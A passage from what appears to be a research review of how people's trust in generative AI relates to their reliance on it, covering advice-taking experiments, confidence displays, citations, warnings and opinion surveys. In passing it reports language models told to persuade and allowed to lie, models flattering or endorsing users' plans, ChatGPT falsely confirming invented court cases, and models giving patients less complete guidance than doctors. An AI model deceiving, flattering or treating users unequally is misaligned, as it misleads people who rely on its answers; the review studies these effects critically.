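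Averages can also hide differences in how people use advice. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, point out that an average weight of advice of 0.3 can describe someone who always moves 30 per cent of the way towards the machine's estimate, or someone who adopts the estimate completely 30 per cent of the time and otherwise ignores it. They had 89 people make many simple visual estimates so that they could analyse each person separately. Most people's behaviour fitted a simple averaging rule best, but some gave more or less weight to advice that was far from their own estimate. Knowing which habit a person has would help in comparing trust with reliance, because a general trust rating might predict how far she usually moves but not which estimates she adopts outright.

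### What the question asks, and when

Raees and Papangelis describe trust as a broad impression of a system and reliance as a case-by-case judgement, so someone can rate a chatbot highly overall and still reject its advice about a rash. Questions about trust in technology in general are even less specific to a particular decision, which may be why propensity to trust hardly predicted switching in Kopka and colleagues' study. Population surveys that ask about "AI" have the same weakness.

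A general propensity to trust technology could still affect reliance indirectly. The dermatologists who were more inclined to trust technology reported more trust in the particular AI, and those who reported more trust relied on it more. But if both correlations are modest, the indirect relationship is weak. For example, if propensity correlated with trust at 0.5 and trust with reliance at 0.3, with no other connection between propensity and reliance, those two would correlate at only 0.15.

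It also matters when people rate their trust. A rating given before a decision can help predict it, but a later one may also reflect the decision itself, the person's wish to justify it or any feedback they have received. Srinivasan and Thomason collected each rating before the next piece of advice, so the ratings could help predict the next decision. Their design still cannot prove that trust caused that decision, because an AI error on the previous problem could have lowered the rating and separately made the person more careful.

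### Measurement error

Random error in either measure weakens a correlation. Statisticians describe the amount of error with a reliability score, which in this sense has nothing to do with how often a machine is right. It is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences between people. If researchers know the reliability of both measures, they can estimate what the correlation would be without the error:

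corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of trust measure × reliability of reliance measure)

Kopka and colleagues report a reliability of 0.94 for their trust statements, but they measured reliance with one yes-or-no decision per person, which is a poor guide to how that person generally behaves. Each participant saw only one of 27 cases, so someone who would usually follow the AI might have received a case where its advice seemed absurd. If that single decision had a reliability of 0.50, correcting for unreliability in both measures would raise the observed correlation from 0.35 to 0.35 / √(0.94 × 0.50), or about 0.51. Trust would then account for 26 per cent of the variation in reliance instead of 12 per cent.

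The corrected correlation depends heavily on the assumed reliability of 0.50. It would be 0.40 with a reliability of 0.80, and 0.66 with a reliability of 0.30. The 0.94 may be too high, because it measures how consistently people answered five very similar statements in one sitting, not whether they would give the same answers a week later.

Correction estimates how closely trust is related to a person's usual reliance, which matters for testing Lee and See's theory. But it doesn't help a hospital predict whether a particular patient will follow a particular recommendation, because chance still affects that decision.

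Measurement error cannot explain all the weak results either. Küper and colleagues calculated weight of advice from 24 decisions per dermatologist, which should have made it steadier than a single choice, but its correlation with self-reported trust was still only 0.24. Their measures of appropriate reliance were less reliable because they used fewer cases, averaging about six per dermatologist for RAIR and fewer than three for RSR.

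### Workload and self-confidence

Patton expected overloaded operators to rely on automation whether or not they trusted it, which would weaken the correlation between trust and reliance. The few studies that varied workload and measured both trust and behaviour gave mixed results. In one, a heavier workload raised both trust and compliance with alarms, but people relied on the absence of an alarm most when they had less to do. In another, a heavier workload affected neither trust nor reliance, although people looked at the automated task less.

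In a third study, by Karpinsky and colleagues, people looked at the automated task less as their workload rose, even though their trust in the automation fell. This is a problem for Patton's suggestion that monitoring might measure trust, because a researcher with only the eye-tracking data would have concluded that trust was rising.

Patton's own experiments suggest that people's use of automation depends on how hard they find the work. In a simulated warehouse, making the task harder did not change how often people used the automation, but it did not change their self-confidence either. In a task of detecting hostile ships, use differed only between the easiest and hardest of four difficulty levels. In a later experiment, perceived workload did influence use, as did changes in the gap between people's trust in the automation and their confidence in themselves.

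If reliance depends on the gap between people's trust in a machine and their confidence in their own ability, as it seemed to in the pasteurisation experiments, trust alone will often predict reliance badly. Someone who rates her trust at 6 out of 10 and her own ability at 8 has less reason to use the machine than someone who rates them at 5 and 3.

### More trust, same decision

Average trust ratings can differ sharply between advisors without a detectable difference in people's behaviour. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that ratings of advisors broadly mirrored reliance on them. But *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found a large difference in trust and no detectable difference in behaviour. Participants in the second study entered a lottery for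 a real £97 prize and decided how much of it they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody.

People rated the AI advisor's trustworthiness at 5.64 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.35 for the human advisor. They also found the AI more rational and convincing, and said it changed their minds slightly more. But average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Each average was uncertain by about £4 either way, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

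One possible reason is that the AI and the human advisors suggested similar amounts, £36.70 and £35.90 on average. Trust may affect how much weight people give to advice, but following either suggestion would have led to a similar donation. Still, if people had given the AI's suggestions much more weight, their donations should have moved closer to £36.70, and there was no sign of that. However, many people had no suggestion to follow, because the AI named an amount in only 64 per cent of conversations and human advisors did so in 33 per cent.

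The AI also endorsed the person's plan more often, explicitly or implicitly doing so in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisors, and it never openly challenged the plan. Raees and Papangelis warn that people may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, without assessing its advice. In this experiment, people who judged the AI more trustworthy also tended to say that it had agreed with them more, although the correlation was only 0.22. Someone who already plans to give £20 may trust the AI more after it calls that a generous choice, without changing the amount she gives.

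## Do users' trust and reliance follow the accuracy of generative AI?

Operators in the pasteurisation experiments could see when a pump failed, but someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule may never learn whether its answer was right, and so may learn little about how far to trust it. Jones and colleagues tested how much such feedback matters by giving participants advisors with good or bad records and telling only some participants which advice had been correct.

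### Advisors with good and bad records

Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how confident they were. One question asked whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

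The advisor argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four conversations, that answer was right every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, the advisor always argued against the participant's first answer, and the researchers recorded how many participants switched answers.

Participants learned the right answer after each conversation in Experiment 1 but not in Experiment 2. Experiment 3 randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. Experiment 4 gave everyone feedback and compared a language model with human advisors. The table shows the share of participants who switched in the fifth conversation.

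| Experiment | Feedback | Advisor always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, language model | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human advisor | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

People who received feedback relied much more on a language model that had been right, but the model's record made no detectable difference to people who received none. In Experiment 3, without feedback, the model that was never right persuaded 48 per cent of people, against 38 per cent for the model with a good record, but that gap could easily be due to chance. With only 97 people in those two groups, a good record might still have raised the share persuaded by up to about 10 points, which is far less than the 46-point difference with feedback.

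The percentages are not directly comparable across experiments because the final questions differed. In Experiments 1 and 2, the final question was one the participant had felt unsure about. In Experiment 3, it was the one they had most confidently answered correctly, so the advisor's answer was always wrong. The 67 per cent who followed the previously helpful model therefore gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of.

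Participants reasonably trusted an advisor with a perfect record, but that trust didn't help them judge whether a particular answer was right. In Experiment 1, the advisor was right on about half of the final questions, and participants' accuracy on those questions was 51 per cent before the conversation and 47 per cent after it. In Lee and See's terms, feedback improved the resolution of participants' trust between good and bad advisors but didn't make that trust specific to each answer.

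### Reliance that starts high

Jones and colleagues conclude that people tend to trust language models at first and lose trust when they see errors. In the first conversation of Experiment 4, before people had seen how accurate the model was, 83 per cent of those who disagreed with it switched to its answer. Over the first four conversations of Experiment 1, the rate of switching fell from 77 to 54 per cent when the model was right half the time, and from 56 to 35 per cent when it was never right.

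A good record may also add a little trust. In one comparison from Experiment 4, among conversations in which the model was equally likely to be right, switching rose from 74 per cent at the start to 90 per cent after four correct answers (p = 0.04). The evidence was weaker in another version of the analysis. Because reliance started so high, it had little room to rise.

Human advisors gained no significant benefit from a good record. Jones and colleagues suggest that this was because they often explained right answers badly. When arguing for a true answer, human advisors made false statements in 35 per cent of conversations, compared with about 5 per cent for the language model. One claimed that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". In Experiment 3, even a bare statement of the answer persuaded more people after a good record (25 per cent against 6), so a bad explanation may do more harm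 than none. Different standards for people and machines probably do not explain the result, since participants with a human advisor could not tell which they were talking to, and 53 per cent thought it was an AI.

### Use without feedback

Lee and See's feedback loop works only if using a system shows people how well it performs. In Gao and Lee's equations, an operator who cannot observe the automation gradually returns to her original opinion of it. Chatbot users may be unable to observe how well a chatbot performs even while they are using it, so frequent use alone may do little to correct excessive trust.

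Participants without feedback noticed some errors. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, those who disagreed with the language model were persuaded in 81 per cent of cases when its answer was right and 48 per cent when it was wrong. But people who had rejected its false claims were no less willing to follow it later. They seem not to have taken its errors on particular questions as evidence that it was unreliable.

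People were also better at resisting false claims when they were already confident. Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that arguing for the truth gave a language model an advantage of about 1 percentage point when the participant was 50 per cent confident, and 17 points when the participant was 90 per cent confident. Someone who consults a chatbot because she doesn't know the answer would therefore have little of this protection.

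Participants' ratings of the advisors sometimes reflected quality when their behaviour did not. In Experiment 2, they were equally likely to follow all three advisors, but rated the always-right one's errors as less frequent (3.0 out of 7) than those of the other two (4.0 each). In Experiment 1, they rated the never-right model's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, yet 61 per cent followed it in the last conversation. A researcher who inferred trust from reliance would have missed these doubts. But the ratings were not very sensitive. In Experiment 2, they did not distinguish the half-right advisor from the never-right one, and reliability ratings did not differ significantly between any of the three.

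The advisors were unlike ordinary chatbots because the researchers told the language models to be as persuasive as possible and allowed them to lie. They also chose questions that people answer wrongly about half the time, and did not pay participants for accuracy. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a chatbot misleads its users. The difference between feedback and no feedback is more likely to apply elsewhere, although real feedback usually arrives late or covers only part of an answer. Records of real conversations could help, but as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, they show what users say next and reveal little about their beliefs or later decisions.

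### Fluency, length and confident wording

Without feedback, people have to judge an answer by its content and presentation. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, cite earlier research in which people found fluent, well-structured answers more trustworthy whether or not they were true. Flattery may also make language models more persuasive. Jones and colleagues found that models that flattered participants in their first message were more likely to persuade them, but the researchers did not vary flattery experimentally.

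*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people who could consult a language model were less willing to say that they didn't know an answer, even when the model's advice was wrong and accuracy earned a reward. The researchers chose obscure questions about films that were likely to make the model invent an answer, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*.

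Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can judge a model's answers from its explanations. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, the probability it assigns internally to its answer, which chatbots do not usually display.

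Their first measure, calibration error, groups answers by confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × gap between average confidence and accuracy)

The second measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random ratings give an AUC of 0.5, and ratings that perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones give 1.

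Suppose a user gives 60 answers a 90 per cent chance of being right, and 42 of them are. She gives another 40 answers a 50 per cent chance, and 20 of them are right. Her calibration error is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.12, and her AUC is about 0.60 if ties count as half. If she had given all 100 answers a 62 per cent chance, her calibration error would have been zero, because 62 of them were right, but her AUC would have been only 0.5, because her ratings would not have separated right answers from wrong ones.

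Participants were only slightly better than chance at telling the models' right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC between 0.59 and 0.60 for each of the three models. The models' own confidence had an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. Participants also had larger calibration errors than the models, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they overestimated the models' accuracy.

Part of that overestimate may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, so GPT-3.5 got only 55 per cent right. People whose expectations were accurate for easier, everyday questions would look overconfident on this set. The choice of questions does not explain the low AUC, though, because the models' own confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better on the same questions.

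A second experiment varied the explanations. People's estimates were lowest when the response included "I am not sure", higher with "I am somewhat sure" and highest with "I am sure". People also gave higher estimates when explanations were longer, but the extra text did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a statement of confidence.

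Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people were right 33 per cent of the time when they overrode the model, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39 per cent of the time. The matched wording might have improved their decisions if they had been able to look the answer up or decline to answer.

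These models are old, but the difficulty remains. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts the AUC of models' confidence at roughly 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In one example, a model that is wrong 25 per cent of the time would have to withhold more than half its correct answers to cut its error rate to 5 per cent. Even a user who knew exactly how confident the model was would accept some errors and reject some correct answers.

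### Citations

Citations should help because they let people check an answer, but they also raise trust among people who don't check. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations raised stated trust even when they were random. People who checked them reported less trust, though they may have checked because they already had doubts.

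In a much larger experiment reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 Americans answers from Google's AI search summaries on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Adding references raised trust in the answers and willingness to share them, and the increase was the same whether the references were valid, broken or invented. References also led people to click more and spend more time on the answers, but this extra inspection was not enough to make trust depend on whether the sources were real.

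Citations can still improve reliance. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, summarised in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers to difficult factual questions, whereas sources reduced their reliance on wrong ones. Readers can check a source and discover that an answer is false, but an explanation from the same model may repeat the error. The two sets of findings are compatible if citations raise trust when readers only glance at them and lower it when readers find that a source doesn't match the answer. Designers who measured only average trust would see the increase and might mistake it for success.

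### Displayed confidence

A product can also show how confident the model is, with a percentage, a label or coloured text. In Li and Aral's experiment, highlighting uncertain passages lowered trust, and highlighting both certain and uncertain passages lowered it less. No group saw only high-confidence highlighting, so the experiment does not establish Li and Aral's conclusion that showing confidence reduces trust whether the confidence is high or low. People who saw highlighting also clicked less and spent less time on the answers, so their lower trust did not lead them to inspect the answers more closely.

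*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* also cites research in which confidence scores made people's trust better calibrated but did not make their decisions more accurate. A score can be well calibrated without showing which answers to doubt, as with the user who gave every answer a 62 per cent chance of being correct.

The effect of showing uncertainty also depends on the level of detail. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more but did not help them find its errors. Showing uncertainty about the AI's answer as a whole made people less confident in their own final answers. Showing uncertainty about relations led people to follow fewer links and do fewer web searches, perhaps because they treated the display as a substitute for checking.

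People also disagree about what a confidence score means. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the source.

Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 Americans a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or a dose of blood-pressure medicine. Some saw a correct answer, and others saw an incorrect one, such as advice to water a snake plant every day. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of the correct answers at 3.78 on average and the incorrect ones at 3.63. Confidence and source labels changed trust slightly at most.

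The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right. Before this, trust in the chatbot had differed by 0.08 standard deviations between people who had seen right and wrong answers. Afterwards it differed by 1.94, and the effect of the labels disappeared. Feedback changed trust far more than any display did, but one answer is weak evidence about a whole chatbot, so people may have overreacted to it. The researchers also reminded them of the result in the question itself, just before asking how they felt. Nobody had to act on an answer, so these are effects on trust rather than reliance.

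### Warnings

Many chatbots carry a notice such as "AI can make mistakes". Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared that notice with a series of cards explaining specific risks, each with an example of a poor answer to a health question. Their 500 participants then read five health conversations with ChatGPT. Trust in AI for health information averaged 3.13 out of 5 with the standard notice and 2.73 with the cards. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks.

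People's confidence about deciding when to use AI did not differ significantly between those who saw the notice (an average of 3.97 out of 5) and those who saw the cards (3.85). Zhou and colleagues had hoped the cards would raise it, but higher confidence would not necessarily have been an improvement. Someone who learns that chatbots fail in unexpected ways may be right to feel less sure of her own judgement. The fall in trust does not show better calibration either, because the researchers did not compare trust with the chatbot's accuracy or observe whether people acted on its advice.

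There is little evidence about simpler disclaimers. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) found them ineffective, but its 52 participants were mostly young and highly educated, and it used only ratings and didn't check whether anyone had read the disclaimer. Short warnings can affect more than trust. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested warnings that language models can be biased and that people can instruct them to persuade. One version also told participants which way the AI would try to push them. As the title indicates, the warnings helped people resist. People warned about a known attempt at persuasion have something definite to discount, whereas a general notice about mistakes doesn't tell them which answer is wrong.

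### Adjusting trust to the task

Outside experiments, people say they are more discriminating. In an open-ended online survey, Ryser and colleagues asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a language model. Of the 187 who used such models, 68 per cent said they had come across a hallucination. About half of users said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20 per cent said it had fallen slightly and 31 per cent said it had fallen a lot.

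Many users described adjusting their trust or checking to suit the task. A quarter said that whether they checked an answer depended on what might happen if it was wrong, for instance verifying material for a university essay but not a piece of trivia. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but reported 70 to 80 per cent trust when the answer had to be correct.

Much of what Ryser and colleagues describe as calibrating trust is better described, in Lee and See's terms, as adjusting reliance. A wrong date matters more when it is going into an essay, although ChatGPT is no more likely to get it wrong. Checking is therefore more worthwhile, even if the person's opinion of ChatGPT stays the same. Trust would become better calibrated only if people expected more errors on the tasks where ChatGPT makes more. The survey did not measure ChatGPT's accuracy, so it cannot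 show whether they did.

People may also learn mainly from obvious errors. More than half of those who had noticed hallucinations said they recognised them by the poor content, and some relied on common sense or a gut feeling. A plausible false answer might pass these tests and strengthen the user's trust. Fourteen per cent of users were unsure whether they had ever seen a hallucination.

Some respondents also contradicted themselves, claiming to check every answer but admitting that they accepted summaries without question. A few seem to have lost trust only when the survey showed them an example. The researchers recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, so the percentages may not hold for the wider public, although the researchers suggest the results are representative.

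### Is accuracy enough?

So far, accuracy has been the standard for judging trust and reliance. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, argue that an accurate answer is not enough to make reliance on it warranted. The user also needs adequate grounds for accepting, checking or challenging it. They propose three further conditions for high-stakes work, all of them necessary:

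- Epistemic humility: the system makes its limits clear in a way the user can act on, and keeps doing so when the user asks for confirmation.
- Epistemic access: the user can in practice inspect the evidence for an answer and challenge it.
- Resistance to epistemic injustice: the system does not discount the knowledge or needs of some people because of who they are.

The American case *Mata v. Avianca* illustrates the first condition. Two lawyers filed a document citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real and received a false confirmation. A warning on the first answer alone would not have prevented that second failure. For the second condition, Karnatak and colleagues cite tests of specialised legal research tools, which gave false or unsupported answers to 17 to 33 per cent of queries. Some answers cited real cases that did not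 support the claim, so a lawyer could find the error only by reading the case. For the third, they cite a test in which models gave more complete medical guidance to people who presented themselves as doctors than to patients with the same problem.

Their argument shows a weakness in measures of appropriate reliance. Suppose two lawyers each accept a correct citation from a chatbot, one because she has read the case and the other because the formatting looks professional. If both had first given a wrong answer, RAIR would score them identically, even though the second lawyer would have accepted an invented case just as readily. The participants who followed good advice in Jones and colleagues' Experiment 2 were much like the second lawyer, since they followed an advisor with a bad record equally often.

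The claim that all three conditions are always necessary is less convincing. People reasonably rely on a thermometer without knowing its margin of error or inspecting how it works, if they have good evidence that it is accurate. A translator who had checked a program's work on thousands of similar sentences could have enough reason to trust its next translation, even if the output included no sources or signs of uncertainty. Karnatak and colleagues could reply, often correctly, that generative AI fails too unevenly for past accuracy to be a safe guide. But that is a reason to demand better evidence of accuracy on the particular task, and access to sources is only one way of getting it.

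The third condition raises a different problem, because unequal treatment is a serious fault in a system but doesn't necessarily make every user's reliance on it misplaced. If a chatbot gives a doctor full guidance and a patient a vague referral, it treats the patient unfairly and may leave her without help. The doctor may still have excellent grounds for relying on the full guidance.

Admitting the limits of an AI system also helps only if users interpret the admission correctly. Karnatak and colleagues describe an AI research assistant built on World Bank reports. At first it declined to answer 40 to 70 per cent of questions because it had only about 50 reports, and users thought it was incapable. Once it had more than 4,000 reports and declined fewer than 10 per cent of questions, users began to take a refusal to mean that the evidence was missing.

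Lee and See's account can accommodate much of this because it bases trust on process and purpose as well as performance. A user who can inspect an answer's sources learns something about process that she could not learn from a record of right and wrong answers. Karnatak and colleagues also require the system to provide such information at the moment of use. They do not say how much is enough, and they have not tested whether systems that meet their conditions lead people to rely on the right answers more often.

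## Why do people use generative AI that they say they do not trust?

In opinion polls, more people report using generative AI than report trusting it. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University, 2026) surveyed 1,397 American adults by telephone between 19 and 23 March 2026. Fifty-one per cent had used AI to research topics they were curious about, up from 37 per cent in April 2025. But when asked how often they could trust "the information generated by AI", 3 per cent answered almost all of the time, 18 per cent most of the time, 49 per cent only some of the time and 27 per cent hardly ever. The top two answers had totalled 22 per cent the year before (Quinnipiac University, 2025), so trust barely changed while use grew.

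At least 30 per cent of Americans must have used AI for research without trusting it most of the time, since 51 per cent have used it for research and only 21 per cent trust it that much. Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at the university, called this contradiction between use and trust striking, but it is a contradiction only if people need to trust a tool before they can sensibly use it. Someone who once asked a chatbot about volcanoes counts as having used it for research, and someone who trusts it with recipes but not with drug doses could accurately say they trust it "only some of the time".

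### How large is the gap?

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accountancy firm KPMG. They used representative online panels between November 2024 and mid-January 2025 (KPMG, 2025). Sixty-six per cent of respondents intentionally used AI regularly, and 54 per cent were wary of trusting it, though the wary group seems to include people who were merely unsure.

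Totals like these don't show how many people use AI despite distrusting it. Although 66 per cent of people use AI and 54 per cent are wary of it, as few as 20 per cent may do both. In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 58 per cent of Americans trusted AI not much or not at all and that 23 per cent used it regularly. All the regular users could be among the 35 per cent who expressed more trust.

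The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, an American survey organisation, reports trust separately for frequent and infrequent users. From 7 to 9 November 2025, NORC asked 1,090 adults, "In general, how much do you trust the information provided by AI?"

| Use of AI in personal life | Share of adults | Trust its information some or a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 21% | 80% |
| Weekly | 16% | 73% |
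| Occasional | 26% | 56% |
| Never | 38% | 20% |

By these figures, about a fifth of American adults used AI in their personal lives despite having little or no trust in the information it provides, and more than half of that group used it only occasionally. Daily users with little trust made up about 4 per cent of adults. The typical heavy user therefore trusts AI at least somewhat. NORC suggests that trust and use reinforce each other, which would fit Lee and See's feedback loop. But the same pattern would appear if people who already trusted AI were quicker to take it up.

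The wording of the answers also affects the size of the gap between use and trust. NORC reported that 50 per cent of people trusted AI, but this included the 45 per cent who had only "some trust". Quinnipiac University reported 21 per cent, because it counted the 49 per cent who trusted AI "only some of the time" among those with little trust.

An even larger difference appears in the yearly survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reported that in 2025, 84 per cent of developers used or planned to use AI tools but only 33 per cent trusted the accuracy of AI-generated code. Stack Overflow (2026) received 30,903 responses to its next survey. This time it asked how much people trusted "the output from AI tools or AI agents" in their work, and 14,304 people chose among new answers:

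| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that begin "I trust it" and reports that trust rose from 31 per cent to 87 per cent in a year. The comparison isn't sound, because a developer who doubts the accuracy of AI code could honestly choose any of the first three answers. Our World in Data notes that Stack Overflow also changed its question about use in 2026, and that frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey. The new answers are still more useful than the old ones, because they show under what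 conditions developers will act on AI output.

### Using AI, accepting its answer and skipping the check

People can use a chatbot without accepting its output, accept the output after checking it, or accept it unchecked. Distrust should discourage unchecked acceptance most and mere use least. For example, a student who asks a chatbot for objections to her argument might reject them all, include one after looking it up in a textbook, or include one without looking it up.

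Most polls measure only use. Quinnipiac University's list of activities, for example, includes creating images, which 24 per cent of Americans had done with AI. Trust in "information" hardly matters for that task. Gillespie and colleagues came closer to measuring unchecked acceptance. They surveyed more than 32,000 employees, according to the University of Melbourne's *Media and Events*. Two in three reported relying on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI.

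Ryser and colleagues cite the two-in-three figure as a sign that people often trust language models because their answers sound plausible. But the figure is a share of people, so it doesn't show how many outputs went unchecked or what depended on them. An employee might send a chatbot's draft of a lunch invitation without reading it but check every line of a contract. The mistakes are better evidence of misuse because they show that some of the unchecked or badly checked output mattered.

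### Low stakes and cheap checking

People can reasonably accept an answer they do not fully trust when an error would do little harm. Suppose someone gains 1 point by accepting a right answer and gains nothing by ignoring an answer. If she would lose 1 point by accepting a wrong answer, she should accept any answer that is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. If she would lose 9 points, the answer should be more than 90 per cent likely to be right. If her trust is 75 per cent in both cases, she should accept the answer in the first case and reject or check it in the second.

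For *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026) analysed 68 interviews, each about ten minutes long, with students and teachers at a high school. Interviewees were generally more relaxed about using AI for drafts, entertainment and exploratory learning than for news and specialised knowledge. One worried little about accuracy in AI-written stories but was much more sceptical of AI-written news. Another used AI drafts for unimportant work and checked specialised answers against academic sources. Lai and colleagues conclude that how much trust people need before they act on it depends on the stakes. One researcher coded all the interviews, and nobody observed whether the interviewees behaved as they described.

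Low stakes cannot explain all use of AI by people who distrust it. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 20 per cent of Americans had used AI for medical advice and 15 per cent for personal advice. Some of them may trust AI most of the time, and the question about trust does not cover what they did with the advice.

Ease of checking explains more of the programmers' behaviour. Almost half chose the answer about output they could easily verify. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that developers who use AI mostly do so to generate code in areas they already know (67 per cent) and to debug (61 per cent). Only 20 per cent use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems, where mistakes can reach customers before anyone notices them. One of Ryser and colleagues' respondents similarly asked ChatGPT only to shorten or rearrange their own texts,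 and dropped any part of the result they didn't like.

People who use AI without trusting it can still be perfectly calibrated. Suppose a programmer needs 30 minutes to write a function by hand and 2 minutes to run an AI's version through her tests. She correctly expects the AI's version to fail 60 per cent of the time, and when it does, she writes the function herself. She spends an average of 2 + 0.6 × 30 = 20 minutes per function instead of 30, and she would save time as long as the AI succeeded more than once in 15 attempts. She could truthfully report in a survey that she trusts AI only some of the time and uses it all day.

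Her method relies on trusting the tests instead of the AI. If 40 of 100 AI versions are good and all pass, and the tests also pass one in ten of the 60 faulty versions, she will accept 6 faulty versions, or 13 per cent of the code she accepts. Doubting the AI will not help her with those six unless she also knows what her tests miss.

### Pressure, convenience and the lack of an alternative

Half the employees in Gillespie and colleagues' survey felt they would be left behind if they didn't use AI, and the researchers suggest that this pressure may encourage complacent use. Direct orders from employers probably account for little of the use at work, since many employees chose free public tools over the ones their employer provided, and almost half admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy. Pressure at work also cannot explain personal use, which is about as common. In NORC's survey,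 23 per cent of adults used AI daily at work and 21 per cent did so in their personal lives.

Convenience could explain why people use AI they don't trust in both settings, and most employees told Gillespie and colleagues that AI made their work more efficient. But convenience is often hard to separate from the lack of a better alternative, because a source that takes a day to reply may be no use to someone who needs an answer tonight. Programmers usually have alternatives. In Stack Overflow's survey, 83 per cent looked for answers by searching online and 70 per cent by asking AI, so many must do both.

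Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, studied people who preferred AI to a source they trusted more. They interviewed eight computer science graduate students for 60 to 75 minutes each. The students compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering concepts, first without labels and then with labels that were sometimes swapped. Some explanations were correct and others contained common misconceptions. The students also discussed where they went for help.

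The students trusted teaching assistants and instructors more than AI, because these people knew the subject and had seen where students struggle. But the students avoided asking them because they feared looking incompetent or being a nuisance. They doubted AI, citing invented facts and weak mathematics, but used it because it was always available and nobody would judge them for asking. One said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". Another, who knew that AI makes mistakes but could check it in private, admitted, "I use it way more than I probably should".

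Pal and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance may operate independently in education, with trust depending on who seems competent and reliance on who is easy to approach. Their eight interviews cannot establish this, because the students described their habits and the researchers did not record which answers they accepted. A student who asks a chatbot a question at two in the morning is using it but may not believe the answer. Trust may still have influenced the students' preference for the chatbot, since they would presumably have stopped asking if the answers had been worthless. Lee and See's model can explain the finding because it treats effort and circumstances as separate influences on reliance. Fear of embarrassment, for example, can discourage students from asking a person, but it doesn't arise with a pump controller.

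The study shows why a more accurate chatbot, or a better warning, might not change how much students use one. Pal and colleagues suggest giving students anonymous ways to reach human experts, which would directly address their embarrassment about asking for help. They also suggest that AI tutors deliberately leave gaps in their answers to encourage students to consult someone. That seems riskier, because a student who is too embarrassed to ask, or is working at night, would get a worse answer and have nobody to complete it.

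### Distrusting the industry and trusting the tool

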